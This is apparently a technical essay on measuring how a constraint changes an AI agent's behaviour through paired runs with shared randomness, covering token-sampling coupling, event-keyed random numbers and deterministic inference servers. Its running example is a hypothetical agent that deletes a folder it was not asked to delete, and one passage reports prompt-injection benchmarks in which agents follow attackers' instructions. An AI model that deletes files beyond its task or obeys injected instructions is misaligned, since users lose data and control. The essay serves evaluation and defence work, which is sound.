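In about 5% of cases, the unconstrained agent deletes the folder and the instructed agent doesn't. In about 6.3%, one agent moves the folder and the other leaves it alone, so more than half of the disagreements don't involve deletion. With inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C, the disagreement rate rises to 15% of all cases, and disagreements that don't involve deletion make up 10% of all cases.

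A first divergence therefore does not prove that the rule against deletion binds. It does bind in this example, because the probability of deletion falls by a quarter. But if the instruction had left that probability at 0.2 and moved 0.1 of probability from B to C, the traces would still have diverged in at least a tenth of cases. The tester has to check what the two arms did at the point of divergence and whether deletion became less common overall. A placebo sentence can show how often a harmless change of wording also turns "move" into "leave".

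The zeros in the table come from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If option i is picked under p, option j can be picked under q with the same noise only if qⱼ/pⱼ is larger than qᵢ/pᵢ, meaning that j has become more likely relative to i. In the example, the ratios are 0.75 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.33 for C, so choices can only switch from A to B or C, and from B to C. Under this sampler, the instruction can't turn a "move" into a deletion at this step.

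### How long two runs stay together

An agent makes many choices, and the traces remain identical only if the arms agree on all of them. Let aₖ be the probability that they agree on token k, given that they have agreed on every token before it. The chance of no divergence by token t is

S(t) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₜ

Until the two arms diverge, they have generated the same text, and the sampler draws fresh noise for each token. Each factor aₜ, the chance that the arms agree on token t given that they agreed on every earlier token, therefore comes from the agreement formula for a single choice, averaged over the contexts that the still-matching pairs have reached. The chance that the arms first diverge at token t is S(t − 1) × (1 − aₜ), where S(t − 1) is the chance that they agree on all of the first t − 1 tokens.

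If the arms disagree on 1% of tokens, S(t) = 0.99ᵗ. This falls below one half at token 69, which is the median position of the first divergence.

| Disagreement per token | Median first divergence | Pairs still identical after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | token 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | token 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | about token 6,930 | 90% |

The two agents' token probabilities must therefore agree extremely closely for their traces to match throughout a session of several thousand tokens. An instruction that barely changes these probabilities can still make nearly all pairs diverge.

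In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) train search agents by rerunning an episode with one decision changed and the later noise unchanged. They give a bound for cases where the tester knows only the total variation distance between the token probabilities. If that distance is at most ε at each of L tokens, the two continuations are identical with probability at least ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᴸ. For 100 tokens and a distance of 0.1%, the bound is about 82%. If the distance is exactly 1% at every token, the median first divergence lies between tokens 35 and 69, depending on how close Gumbel-max comes to the best possible agreement.

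In real text, the chance of disagreement varies from token to token, unlike in these calculations. Some tokens are almost certain, such as those at the end of a long file name, while others determine what the model does next. If the arms always agree on 99 tokens and disagree 63% of the time on the remaining one, they have about the same chance of getting through all 100 without diverging as they would with 1% disagreement on every token. But in the first case, every divergence occurs at that one token. The position of the first divergence may therefore reflect where the model had a real choice rather than when the constraint became relevant.

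Differences between tasks also complicate the average. Suppose the arms disagree on 2% of tokens in half the tasks and never disagree in the other half. The average disagreement rate is about 1% at the start, but 62% of pairs are still identical at token 69, because the pairs that remain identical come increasingly from the second group. It is therefore better to count first divergences directly than to calculate their distribution from an average disagreement rate.

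A filter on complete commands is easier to interpret because, if nothing else differs, the share of pairs that ever diverge equals the share of unconstrained runs that contain a blocked command. On a shared server, numerical error also causes disagreements. If two runs of the unchanged agent disagree on 0.5% of tokens, their median first divergence is at token 139, so a first divergence at that point in the main comparison could come from numerical error alone.

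Small effects are also easier to detect when paired runs agree for longer. With independent runs, halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to get its direction right. Surio and colleagues prove that with shared seeds the number merely doubles if the share of pairs showing the opposite effect is no larger than the net effect. This condition is most plausible when the two runs rarely diverge except where the constraint matters.

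### After the first divergence

Once the traces differ, the same random numbers no longer do much to keep the runs alike, partly because they may be applied to different parts of the text. If the sampler draws from a single seeded sequence, the noise each token gets depends on how many tokens came before it. If one agent writes "I'll move it" and the other writes "I'll move the folder first", the noise for a later file name in one run may go to a comma in the other. Surio and colleagues avoid this by identifying each piece of noise by its turn, line and position in the line, so that the two runs line up again at the next line. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, likewise stores the noise values to reuse them after changing the prompt.

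Aligning the random numbers correctly doesn't help if the two agents face different options. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* for models in which an agent moves step by step through a fixed set of states. They compare an observed run with what would have happened under different actions. If the next states possible in the alternative run were all impossible at that step of the observed run, the observation gives no information about the relevant noise, so the alternative run's next state has the same probabilities as in a fresh run. Gumbel-max, for example, draws separate noise for every option, so knowing the noise for "move" and "leave" doesn't help predict the noise for "restore backup" and "ask the user".

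A language model usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the two arms rarely have completely separate options. A large D still has a similar effect. If D is 0.9 at some token, the arms agree with probability between 5% and 10% under Gumbel-max.

Two runs can produce the same token but take different actions, because the token's meaning can depend on the situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game with numbered options. An agent that meets a bear picks option 2, which is to hide. If it meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely again, which turns a cautious choice into a reckless one. The paper's remedy is to compare the meaning of the actions, for example by labelling each one as cautious or courageous. An agent that picks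 numbered items from a menu has the same problem when the two runs show it different menus.

The later parts of the runs are still useful for comparing outcomes. Surio and colleagues prove that the average difference in outcome is unbiased however well the coupling works. The environment's random numbers may also stay matched for longer than the tokens do. Sakib gives equivalent tool calls the same random draw, but notes that the draw's effect can depend on what the agent has already done. But the tester can't pair the tenth action after the divergence in one run with the tenth in the other and attribute the difference between them to the constraint.

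### Which conclusions depend on the coupling

Oberst and Sontag begin by asking whether a patient in a malpractice case would have survived if the doctors had acted differently. For an agent, the corresponding question is whether a particular run would have ended in a deletion without the rule. The answer depends on the sampler, even if the tester knows every probability exactly.

Their example has four options with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Changing the action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the original run chose option 2, whose probability stays the same. What would it have chosen if the action had been changed?

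| Sampler | Choice after the change |
|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | always option 3 |
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | always option 4 |
| Gumbel-max | option 2 in 77% of cases, option 4 in 23% |

The first answer looks odd because option 3 became less likely. Gumbel-max rules it out through counterfactual stability. But no set of observed runs can show that Gumbel-max is the right choice, because all three samplers produce the same frequencies in each arm. Chatzi and colleagues likewise argue that we can't say which token a language model would have chosen under other probabilities without specifying how its sampler works. They also found that inverse-CDF runs drifted further from the original text than Gumbel-max runs did.

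The tester chooses the agent's sampler, whereas nobody can inspect the equivalent process in a patient. Anyone with the same setup can therefore check a claim such as "with this seed and this sampler, removing the rule led to a deletion". The claim applies only to that setup, because a different sampler could give a different result even if the agent's average behaviour were identical.

This matters most when a tester counts prevented accidents. Suppose an agent deletes the folder with probability 5% both with and without an instruction, but the instruction changes its other choices enough to make D equal to 0.3. Under Gumbel-max, when one arm chooses an option whose probability hasn't changed, the other arm also chooses it with probability 1/(1 + D), here 77%. In 1,000 pairs, each arm would delete the folder about 50 times, but only about 38 of those deletions would occur in both runs of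 a pair. Someone who looked only at the unconstrained deletions would conclude that the instruction had prevented about 12 of them, although the instructed arm would also have about 12 new ones. With the coupling that reaches the maximum agreement of 1 − D, there would be no prevented or new deletions.

*Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) gives a general bound on how often such mismatches occur. When the constrained arm picks option j, the unconstrained arm also picks it with probability at least 1/(1 + qⱼ/pⱼ), where qⱼ and pⱼ are the option's probabilities in the constrained and unconstrained arms. If an option's probability is the same in both arms, this guarantees only a 50% chance of a match.

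The same uncertainty applies to whole runs. With the failure rates from the earlier worked example, 30% without the constraint and 25% with it, the constraint could appear to prevent failures in 5% to 30% of pairs and cause them in 0% to 25%, with a net reduction of five percentage points in every case.

Sharing random numbers can also change rankings. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* gives an example with two prompts and three models that score 70%, 69% and 69.5% on average. If the tester ranks the models by how often each one beats the others, the third comes first with independent draws, but the first comes first with shared noise. A tester who compares several constraints by the share of tasks on which each one wins could see the same kind of reversal.

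Other conclusions hold under any coupling. Pairing does not change either arm's rate of deletion, so it does not change the difference between the rates. The total variation distance, D, depends only on the probabilities, so at a given decision at least a share D of the choices must differ between the arms, whichever sampler the tester uses. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can calculate D and the change in the probability of deletion at any point where the traces still match, without drawing random numbers.

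## Simulation experiments: keeping each random number tied to the same event

Two runs that start from the same seed can still use their random numbers for different things. Once one run has drawn more numbers than the other, a number that determines whether a tool fails in one run may determine something unrelated in the other. Researchers who simulate epidemics have studied this problem closely because they often compare the same epidemic with and without a vaccine. Their remedy also works for simulated environments used to test AI agents.

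### How one extra draw breaks the pairing

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, call a number's position in an ordinary generator's sequence its draw index. A shared seed pairs two runs properly only if each draw index goes to the same event in both. The paper shows how this fails in a simulation of two people, where only person 1 can get a vaccine. The program works through three steps:

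1. Draw a number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease.
2. If so, draw another number to set person 1's incubation time, the delay before symptoms.
3. Draw a number to decide whether person 2 catches the disease.

Neither person can infect the other in this model, so vaccinating person 1 should make no difference to person 2. Suppose person 1 has a 50% chance of infection without the vaccine and 20% with it, while person 2 always has a 40% chance. A person catches the disease if the number is below that chance. With invented random numbers, the two runs go as follows:

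| Next number | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Person 1 catches the disease | Person 1 stays healthy |
| 0.70 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 stays healthy |
| 0.20 | Person 2 catches the disease | Not used |

The vaccine prevented one infection, but comparing the runs suggests it prevented two. If the last two random numbers had come in the opposite order, person 2 would have caught the disease only in the run with the vaccine, and the vaccine would have seemed to shift the infection from person 1 to person 2. The program, unlike the model, has a causal path from person 1's infection to person 2's outcome through the draw index.

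The averages are still right, because each run is a valid simulation on its own, but the comparison between runs is noisier. With these probabilities, the vaccine prevents person 1's infection in 30% of pairs. In those pairs, person 2's outcome depends on an unrelated random number in each run, so it differs between the runs 48% of the time. The variance of the difference in cases is 0.89 with separate seeds and 0.354 with a shared seed. It would be 0.21 if person 2 always got the same number in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues warn that in larger models the misaligned numbers can make the covariance negative, which makes a shared seed worse than separate seeds.

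Simulators for AI agents can have the same fault. In the published algorithm of *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a stress test for agents, the simulator draws a random number at every tool call to decide whether the call fails. Suppose a rule against deletion leads the coding agent to list a folder's contents before moving it. If the numbers come from one seeded sequence, the extra call takes the next call's number, and every later call gets a different number than in the unconstrained run. The compiler might then time out in only one run, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

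Runs that share a seed can still use the same random number for different events. *Belief-State Engine* uses the same 300 episode seeds for every planning method in each environment, so the methods begin from the same starting states. Whether the later noise also matches depends on how each simulator assigns random numbers to events.

### Computing each number from the event

Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the identity of the event:

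U = g(seed, event)

Here g is a function that scrambles its inputs into a number between 0 and 1 with no visible pattern. The same inputs always give the same number, and different inputs give numbers that behave as if they were independent. The paper calls these event-keyed random numbers. In the example, the program computes person 2's number from the seed, the word "infection" and the label "person 2". Person 1's incubation time has its own key. If person 1 stays healthy, the program doesn't compute that number, and the other random numbers stay the same.

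This restores **execution invariance**, which means that the simulator uses the same random number for any event that happens in both runs, whatever happened earlier in either run. Some events happen in only one run, and this is not a fault. If a vaccine saves someone who later has a child, simulating the child's life needs random numbers that the other run never uses.

The method adds little computing time. Buffalo and colleagues cite speed measurements for two suitable generators, Philox and Threefry. Compared with the Mersenne Twister, a widely used ordinary generator, Philox is about half as fast and Threefry is about 5% faster. Computing complicated keys takes extra time.

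*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) shows how much proper alignment helps in an earlier system. The system gave each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, reset each stream to a known position at every time step, and had each simulated person read from a fixed place in it. Klein and colleagues compared this with the usual single generator, using the same seeds for both scenarios under each method.

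One experiment simulated 100,000 people and a treatment that prevents severe bleeding after childbirth. Alignment cut the number of simulations needed to measure the change in maternal deaths by a factor of 38 when 10% of mothers received the treatment, but only by a factor of 3 when 90% did. At low coverage, the treatment leaves most of the simulated population unaffected, so nearly all the differences between runs using a single generator are noise that alignment can remove.

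Alignment also helped less over time. In a simulation of a circumcision programme that lowers men's risk of catching HIV, it reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 24 after 5 years, 2.3 after 20 and 1.4 after 50, by which time the programme had affected most of the population, directly or indirectly. With a single generator, many pairs of runs seemed to show the programme causing infections. Very few aligned pairs did, and in those the harm was real within the model, because preventing one infection can set off a chain of events that leads to others.

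Agent tests will probably follow the same pattern. Aligned random numbers should help most when the constraint rarely changes what the agent does, and least near the end of a session in which the two runs have been doing different things for hours.

### Deciding what counts as the same event

The simulator can't match events until someone decides which ones correspond. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has a scheduled examination at a clinic. In one run the patient sees an infectious health worker, J. In the other run J is absent, and the patient sees K, who is equally infectious. The program needs a random number to decide whether the patient catches the disease. There are two reasonable ways to key it:

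- **By contact slot.** The key contains the day, the patient and the position of the appointment in the patient's schedule. Both runs use the same number, so the patient's outcome is the same with J and K.
- **By pair of people.** The key contains the day, the patient and the worker. Replacing J with K gives a new number, so the outcomes may differ.

Keying by slot assumes that the model includes everything about the workers that affects the risk. Keying by pair allows for differences that the model leaves out, but then the two runs can't show what would have happened to this patient if K had replaced J, and can only contribute to an average over many patients. Neither method is correct in general, and the program can't choose between them automatically. Using an ordinary generator is also a choice, because it treats two events as the same if they have the same draw index.

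The same question comes up with agents. Suppose one run reads a customer's order directly and the other finds the same order through a search. If the key contains only the order, both runs get the same random number and a fault can hit both, which suits a fault in the database record. If the key also contains the tool, each run gets its own number, which suits a fault in one tool's connection to the database.

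Buffalo and colleagues give three practical rules for keys:

- **Separate distinct events.** If a model draws a daily infection number for each person but leaves the day out of the key, the person gets the same number every day. The number then acts as a lifetime level of susceptibility.
- **Leave out anything the intervention changes.** A key that contains today's number of cases gives everyone new random numbers as soon as the vaccine prevents one case.
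- **Use stable names.** If a program numbers newborns in order of birth, one extra birth renames every later child. The paper suggests building a child's name from the parent's name and the child's place among that parent's children.

Files, tickets and orders that an agent creates need stable names for the same reason. If a simulated help desk numbers its tickets in order, one extra ticket in the constrained run changes the number of every later ticket. Naming each ticket by its customer and its place among that customer's tickets avoids most of these changes.

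### The placebo check and its limit

One way to test a simulator is to add an intervention that has no effect, such as the zero-efficacy vaccine that Buffalo and colleagues use. The program still draws a random number for each recipient to decide whether the vaccine works, but it never does. The outcomes should exactly match those of a run without the vaccine. If they differ, the simulator has a fault, because the extra draws have changed the random numbers used for other events.

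If they match, the simulator may still have a fault, as the two-person program shows. It applies the vaccine by lowering person 1's chance of infection, without an extra draw. At zero efficacy, the chance stays at 50% and the program draws the same numbers in the same order, so it passes the check. The fault appears only when the vaccine prevents an infection and the program skips the incubation draw.

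For an agent simulator, the tester can take the agent out of the check by replaying a fixed list of tool calls. The empty intervention might be a filter that inspects every call and allows all of them. A stricter version also inserts one harmless call, such as reading an unrelated file, and compares the random numbers that all the other calls receive. This catches the draw-index shift that the empty filter could miss. It is better to compare the numbers than the results, because an extra call can legitimately change a result by using up a rate limit. (A placebo instruction tests the agent's response to added text, which is a separate question.)

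The tester can also count the events that have no match. *Common Random Numbers*, the documentation of the simulation package CompetingClocks, describes a recorder that stores the generator's state for each event and reuses it in later runs. The package counts the events that have no stored state, and a high count means that sharing numbers will probably reduce the variance very little. In an agent test, logging every event key lets the tester make the same count and see how quickly the two runs stop having events in common.

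### How much of the variation comes from the environment

Researchers who train agents have shared random numbers between runs for decades. Sakib cites the early example of PEGASUS, a method from 2000 by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan that fixes a simulator's randomness while searching for a better policy (the agent's way of choosing actions). TRPO, a training method from 2015, includes a "vine" procedure that tries several actions from the same state with common random numbers. *OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites both methods as close precedents for its own work on card games.

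Sakib applies event keys to a language-model agent in a simulated back office. The key for a tool fault contains the tool, the resource (such as a particular order) and a repeat index, which counts how many times the agent has made that call on that resource. The repeat index lets a retry succeed after a temporary failure. The key leaves out free text, such as the reason for a refund, so an agent can't get a different random draw by rewording a request. Sakib's first version keyed faults by the call's position in the run, which the paper lists as a defect because it has the same draw-index problem.

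Sakib splits the variance of the reward R (a run's score) to see what sharing these random numbers achieves. A schedule is the full set of environment draws for a run.

Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

The environment part, σ²_env, is how much the agent's average reward changes from one schedule to another. The policy part, σ²_pol, is how much the reward varies when the same agent repeats the task with the same schedule. For two runs of one agent that sample their tokens independently, the variance of the difference is:

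- 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate schedules
- 2σ²_pol with a shared schedule

Sharing the schedule removes the environment's part of the variance in the difference between the two agents. Suppose each agent succeeds half the time, which gives each a variance of 0.25, and the environment accounts for 35% of that. The variance of the difference then falls from 0.5 to 0.325.

Sakib measured the environment's share by running 16 tasks with eight schedules each and eight runs per schedule. With faults in 25% of tool calls, the share was 33% to 38% before training and 44% to 53% after. At those values, comparisons with separate schedules would need about 1.5 to 2.1 times as many pairs as comparisons with shared schedules for the same precision.

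The saving may be smaller when only one arm has a constraint. The environment part cancels fully only if each schedule raises or lowers both arms' results by the same amount. A rule that limits retries, for example, could make a temporary failure fatal in the constrained arm and harmless in the other. The policy part also reflects more than the agent's choices, because it includes cases where the agent's actions determine how much damage a fault does.

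*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) measures the environment's contribution by experiment. Its agents play games and don't use language models to choose actions. At certain points in Craftax, a survival game, the software copies the game, runs the agent forward seven times for 20 steps each, and continues from the best result. The paper defines dispersion as the gap between the best of the seven scores and their average.

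The mean dispersion was 0.455 when each copy had its own environment randomness. It fell to 0.142, a drop of about 69%, when all copies shared that randomness but still sampled their own actions. The share of decisions in which all seven copies scored the same rose from 58.5% to 84.8%. Most of the apparent benefit of choosing the best copy had come from lucky events in the game. With separate randomness, all seven copies had started with the same action in 85% of decisions.

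The effect on whole games was in the same direction. The average score was 36.0 with separate randomness, 31.5 with shared randomness, and 32.1 with no copying. With only 30 games per condition, the researchers take this as a sign of the effect's direction. They also tie each shared random number to a step of the game rather than to an event. After two copies take different actions, the same number may be used for different things in each, so some of the remaining 31% could be misaligned noise.

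Hu and colleagues do match events by type. In Leduc, a small poker game used to test algorithms, they dealt the same hidden cards to both runs of a comparison and gave corresponding chance events the same random number. If a run ended early, they kept the numbers for its missing events reserved. Over 100,000 comparisons, the variance of the difference in winnings fell about 56%, from 41.1 to 18.1.

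All three projects keep the agents' own sampling separate. Admoni and colleagues point out that sharing it too would make the copies run identically, leaving nothing to choose between.

### What less noise did for training

Sakib then tested whether less noisy comparisons help an agent learn. The training method runs the same task several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model to make the better runs more likely. If one run fails because of an unlucky outage, training may make good actions less likely. With a shared schedule, every run in the group faces the same underlying faults.

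The experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, trained for 100 steps with 24 tasks per step and eight runs per task. Sakib trained three models with shared schedules and three with separate ones, first with tool faults and then with a grader that wrongly failed 10% of correct runs.

| | Tool faults | Grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final success, shared schedules | 66.8% | 89.4% |
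| Final success, separate schedules | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Average difference in learning curve (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.037 | +0.003 |
| 95% interval for that difference | −0.004 to +0.078 | −0.029 to +0.033 |
| Met the registered criterion | No | No |

Under tool faults, final success was 5.1 points higher on average with shared schedules (the rounded rates in the table differ by 5.0). The gains for the three training seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But Sakib had registered a stricter criterion, based on success throughout training. The average difference in the learning curve had to be at least 0.03, and all three seeds had to show a gain. The average met the threshold, but one seed showed a loss of 0.002. Sakib also discloses that one of the paired runs had finished before the registration. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that sharing schedules speeds up learning.

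Sharing a schedule also produced more groups in which every run received the same reward, which leaves the method nothing to learn from. Under tool faults, this happened in 52% to 54% of the eight-run groups with a shared schedule, compared with about 13% of those with separate schedules. Similarly, if a fault makes both arms of an agent test fail, the pair provides no information about how the constraint affects success on that task.

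Sakib also proves that sharing can make training noisier while making comparisons more precise. In the counterexample, an agent is equally likely to choose the correct or the incorrect answer, and the grader fails 10% of correct answers. With eight runs per group, sharing the grader's errors lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the gradient used to update the model from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

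This is because a shared error makes the grader fail every correct run in a group at once, so all eight rewards, and therefore the adjustment, are zero. When errors are independent, the grader fails none of the correct runs in about two thirds of groups, and when it does fail one, the other correct runs usually still push the model in the right direction.

This didn't happen in the trained language model, where sharing random numbers lowered the variance of the basic form of the gradient at all eight stages of training that Sakib checked. The variance fell by 21% to 30% for grader errors and by 40% to 63% for tool faults. But less noise doesn't guarantee better training. In a small check with three training seeds, Hu and colleagues found that separate random numbers made the comparisons noisier but produced the less exploitable poker strategy every time.

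A tester who isn't training a model faces a related trade-off. Shared schedules make the difference between the arms easier to measure, but they make each arm's failure rate harder to estimate if many runs use the same schedule. If the environment accounts for 35% of the variance, eight runs on one schedule give about as much information about the average failure rate as 2.3 runs on separate schedules.

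### What to key in an agent test

The designer of an agent test has to choose a key for every source of chance in the environment. The table gives a reasonable starting point. Every key also includes the pair's seed, and none includes the arm's name.

| Source of chance | Put in the key | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Task, tool, resource, attempt number | Wording of the request, total calls so far |
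| Simulated user's goal and temperament | Task | Anything said in the conversation |
| Simulated user's wording | Task, turn, position in the reply | Total tokens so far |
| Starting files and records | Task, name of the item | Order of creation |
| Outside changes during the run | Task, item, simulated time | Number of steps the agent has taken |
| Order of tools in the prompt | Task, tool | Order in which the software loads them |
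| Random grading errors | Task | Everything the agent did |

Published tests differ in what they use to select tool faults. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) uses the task, the tool's name, the call slot, the point of failure and a seed, and gives agents with and without a hint the same fault schedule. The slot has to count calls to that tool or resource, because an extra call to anything else would shift a count of all calls. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes its comparisons as matched, but its fault seeds depend on the method under test and the step index, so different methods can meet different faults at the same step. In a constraint test, making the seed depend on whether the agent is constrained would give the two arms different random faults from the start.

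Two agents that encounter the same fault can still end up with different information. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines fault-injection tests, points out that one agent may later make a call that exposes a false result while another never does, even if both finish with the same outcome. The tester should therefore record both the fault and what each agent saw after it.

**Simulated users.** When a second language model plays the customer, both arms need the same model with the same instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The user's sampling noise may matter less on average. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test, ran its simulated user at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the overall share of runs in which the attack failed only moved from 71.6% to 73.0%. However, one group of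 tasks changed by 15 points, and a stable average doesn't show that individual pairs stay the same. The designer can use the seed to fix the customer's goal and patience before the conversation starts. Once the agents' messages differ, the customer's replies will too, even with matched noise.

**World state.** Both arms should start from the same snapshot, including details that seem irrelevant. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied a benchmark that checks whether agents follow an attacker's instructions. Its software listed the tools in an order that depended on a hidden Python seed. Changing only that seed changed the result for 7 to 59 of 400 cases, depending on the model. Sorting the tools by name made the order repeatable, but the order still affected the results. The attackers' tools came first because their names were capitalised,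 and attacks on one model succeeded 19 percentage points more often than with the reverse order.

Bounite and Iklassov then gave each case its own shuffled order, computed from a key and the tools themselves. After this, changing the Python seed had no effect on the results for any of the seven models. They recommend using the same keys in both arms and repeating the comparison with several keys, since any one order can favour an attack. A defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result lowered one model's attack rate under all eight new keys, by 4.8 points on average. In two earlier comparisons, each with a single Python seed, the reductions were 4.5 and 1.8 points.

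The agent must not be able to read the seed or the schedule. Both runs share the deal, but Hu and colleagues take care that a player's choices can't depend on the opponent's hidden cards. A coding test would have the same problem if the agent could read a file listing the upcoming faults.

Sakib gives the grader its own random draw for each run, separate from the tool calls, so an extra call can't change the grade. If both runs of a pair are correct and share this draw, the grader wrongly fails both or neither, so random grading errors no longer create a difference between them. This works for errors that the simulator adds on purpose, but a language model that grades two different answers may still make a mistake on only one of them.

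Crashed runs need their own outcome category. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded. They mark such cases as inconclusive and report how many there are. Otherwise, a constraint that crashes the software could appear to make the agent safe.

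## Laboratory tests: fixed seeds and temperature in language models

Event keys control the environment's random numbers. To control the model's choices as well, a tester needs the same sampling noise in both arms and a server that always computes the same probabilities for the same context. Ordinary servers often compute different probabilities for the same context, even at temperature zero.

### Why the same prompt gets different probabilities

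The calculations that produce a token almost never depend on which core of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests computes exactly the same probabilities. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, and every result was identical to the last digit. This is evidence against a common explanation for why repeated runs can differ, which is that the GPU's parallel cores might finish in an unpredictable order and add numbers in that order.

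The set of requests changes. With a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum alone. Doing this with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results.

Suppose a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04, and the chip rounds to three significant digits after every addition. If one core adds the numbers from left to right, 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04 rounds back to 10.0 at every step, so the total is 10.0. If two cores add four numbers each, the first gets 10.0 and the second gets 0.16, and their sum of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. A rival token with a score of 10.1 therefore beats this token on the busy server, where one core does the whole sum, but not on the quiet one, where two cores share it.

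Real chips keep more digits, so the changes are far smaller and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But they are hard to avoid. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the true sum is zero.

Besides load, the number or type of GPUs can affect a model's responses at temperature zero, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse for models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

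### A thousand completions at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

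That first split is a poor guide to when a typical pair diverges. Two completions picked at random would differ at token 103 only about 1.6% of the time. Most pairs diverge later, and fewer than 8% match to the end, because no single completion makes up more than 7.8% of the sample. A tester who added a safety rule to one arm of this experiment would have seen over 90% of pairs differ even if the rule had no effect.

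The researchers then replaced the parts of the software that added numbers in a load-dependent order. All 1,000 completions came out identical.

### Making the sums independent of load

The replacements are batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three kinds of operation need them: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales the model's internal values), and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

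Attention is the hardest of the three. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the work across four cores, with 250 tokens each. Under a different load, it might use a different number of pieces. The batch-invariant version instead fixes the size of the pieces, for example three of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the additions always happen in the same groups.

This matters especially for agents, which send a growing context back to the model at every step. Servers often cache their work on earlier tokens and reuse it. The order of the sums must then be the same however many tokens are cached. Otherwise, a run with cached context could differ from one without it.

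Determinism makes the server slower. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short outputs with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, in 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version, a slowdown of 61.5%. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported slowdowns for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The slowdown averaged 34.35% with two of the three attention programs tested and was 45% to 55% with the third, Triton.

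The 61.5% and 34.35% figures come from different workloads. Thinking Machines generated about 100 tokens per request, while the SGLang developers used 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens of input and the same amount of output. The improvement therefore reflects the choice of test as well as better software.

To check that the outputs matched, the developers ran the same prompts in 50 trials, varying the number and kind of other requests in each batch. A single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, but each prompt produced the same output every time in deterministic mode.

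They also had to replace the sampler for temperatures above zero, because PyTorch's standard function doesn't give repeatable results when batches change. The new sampler uses Gumbel-max sampling and, much like an event key, computes the noise directly from each request's seed, so other people's requests can't use up a test's random numbers.

With further changes to the training software, two separate training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. If the constraint is a training penalty, a tester could use this setup to train one model with the penalty and one without it from the same seed. The tester could then be sure that the penalty caused any difference between the two models, but would still have only one pair to compare.

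### What serving software offers in late 2026

The first deterministic version of SGLang supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and not mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts example and covers chips from several manufacturers.

Two of its defaults could mislead a tester:

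- **A seed works without deterministic mode.** The request then fixes the sampling noise but not the order of the sums, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge.
- **Deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the request contains another.** A tester who relies on the default gives every task the same sampling seed, and repeating a task adds no new observations.

vLLM, another widely used open-source program, offers a similar mode. The developers still label it a beta feature in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Their list of tested models ranges from versions with under a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and their example combines a seed with a temperature of 0.7, so the mode is not restricted to temperature zero.

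A tester should still check the experiment's own setup. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first implementation on their own machines and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model named in the developers' original claim, and the software has changed since. A tester can check quickly by sending one prompt repeatedly with the same seed while varying the other traffic, then counting the different outputs.

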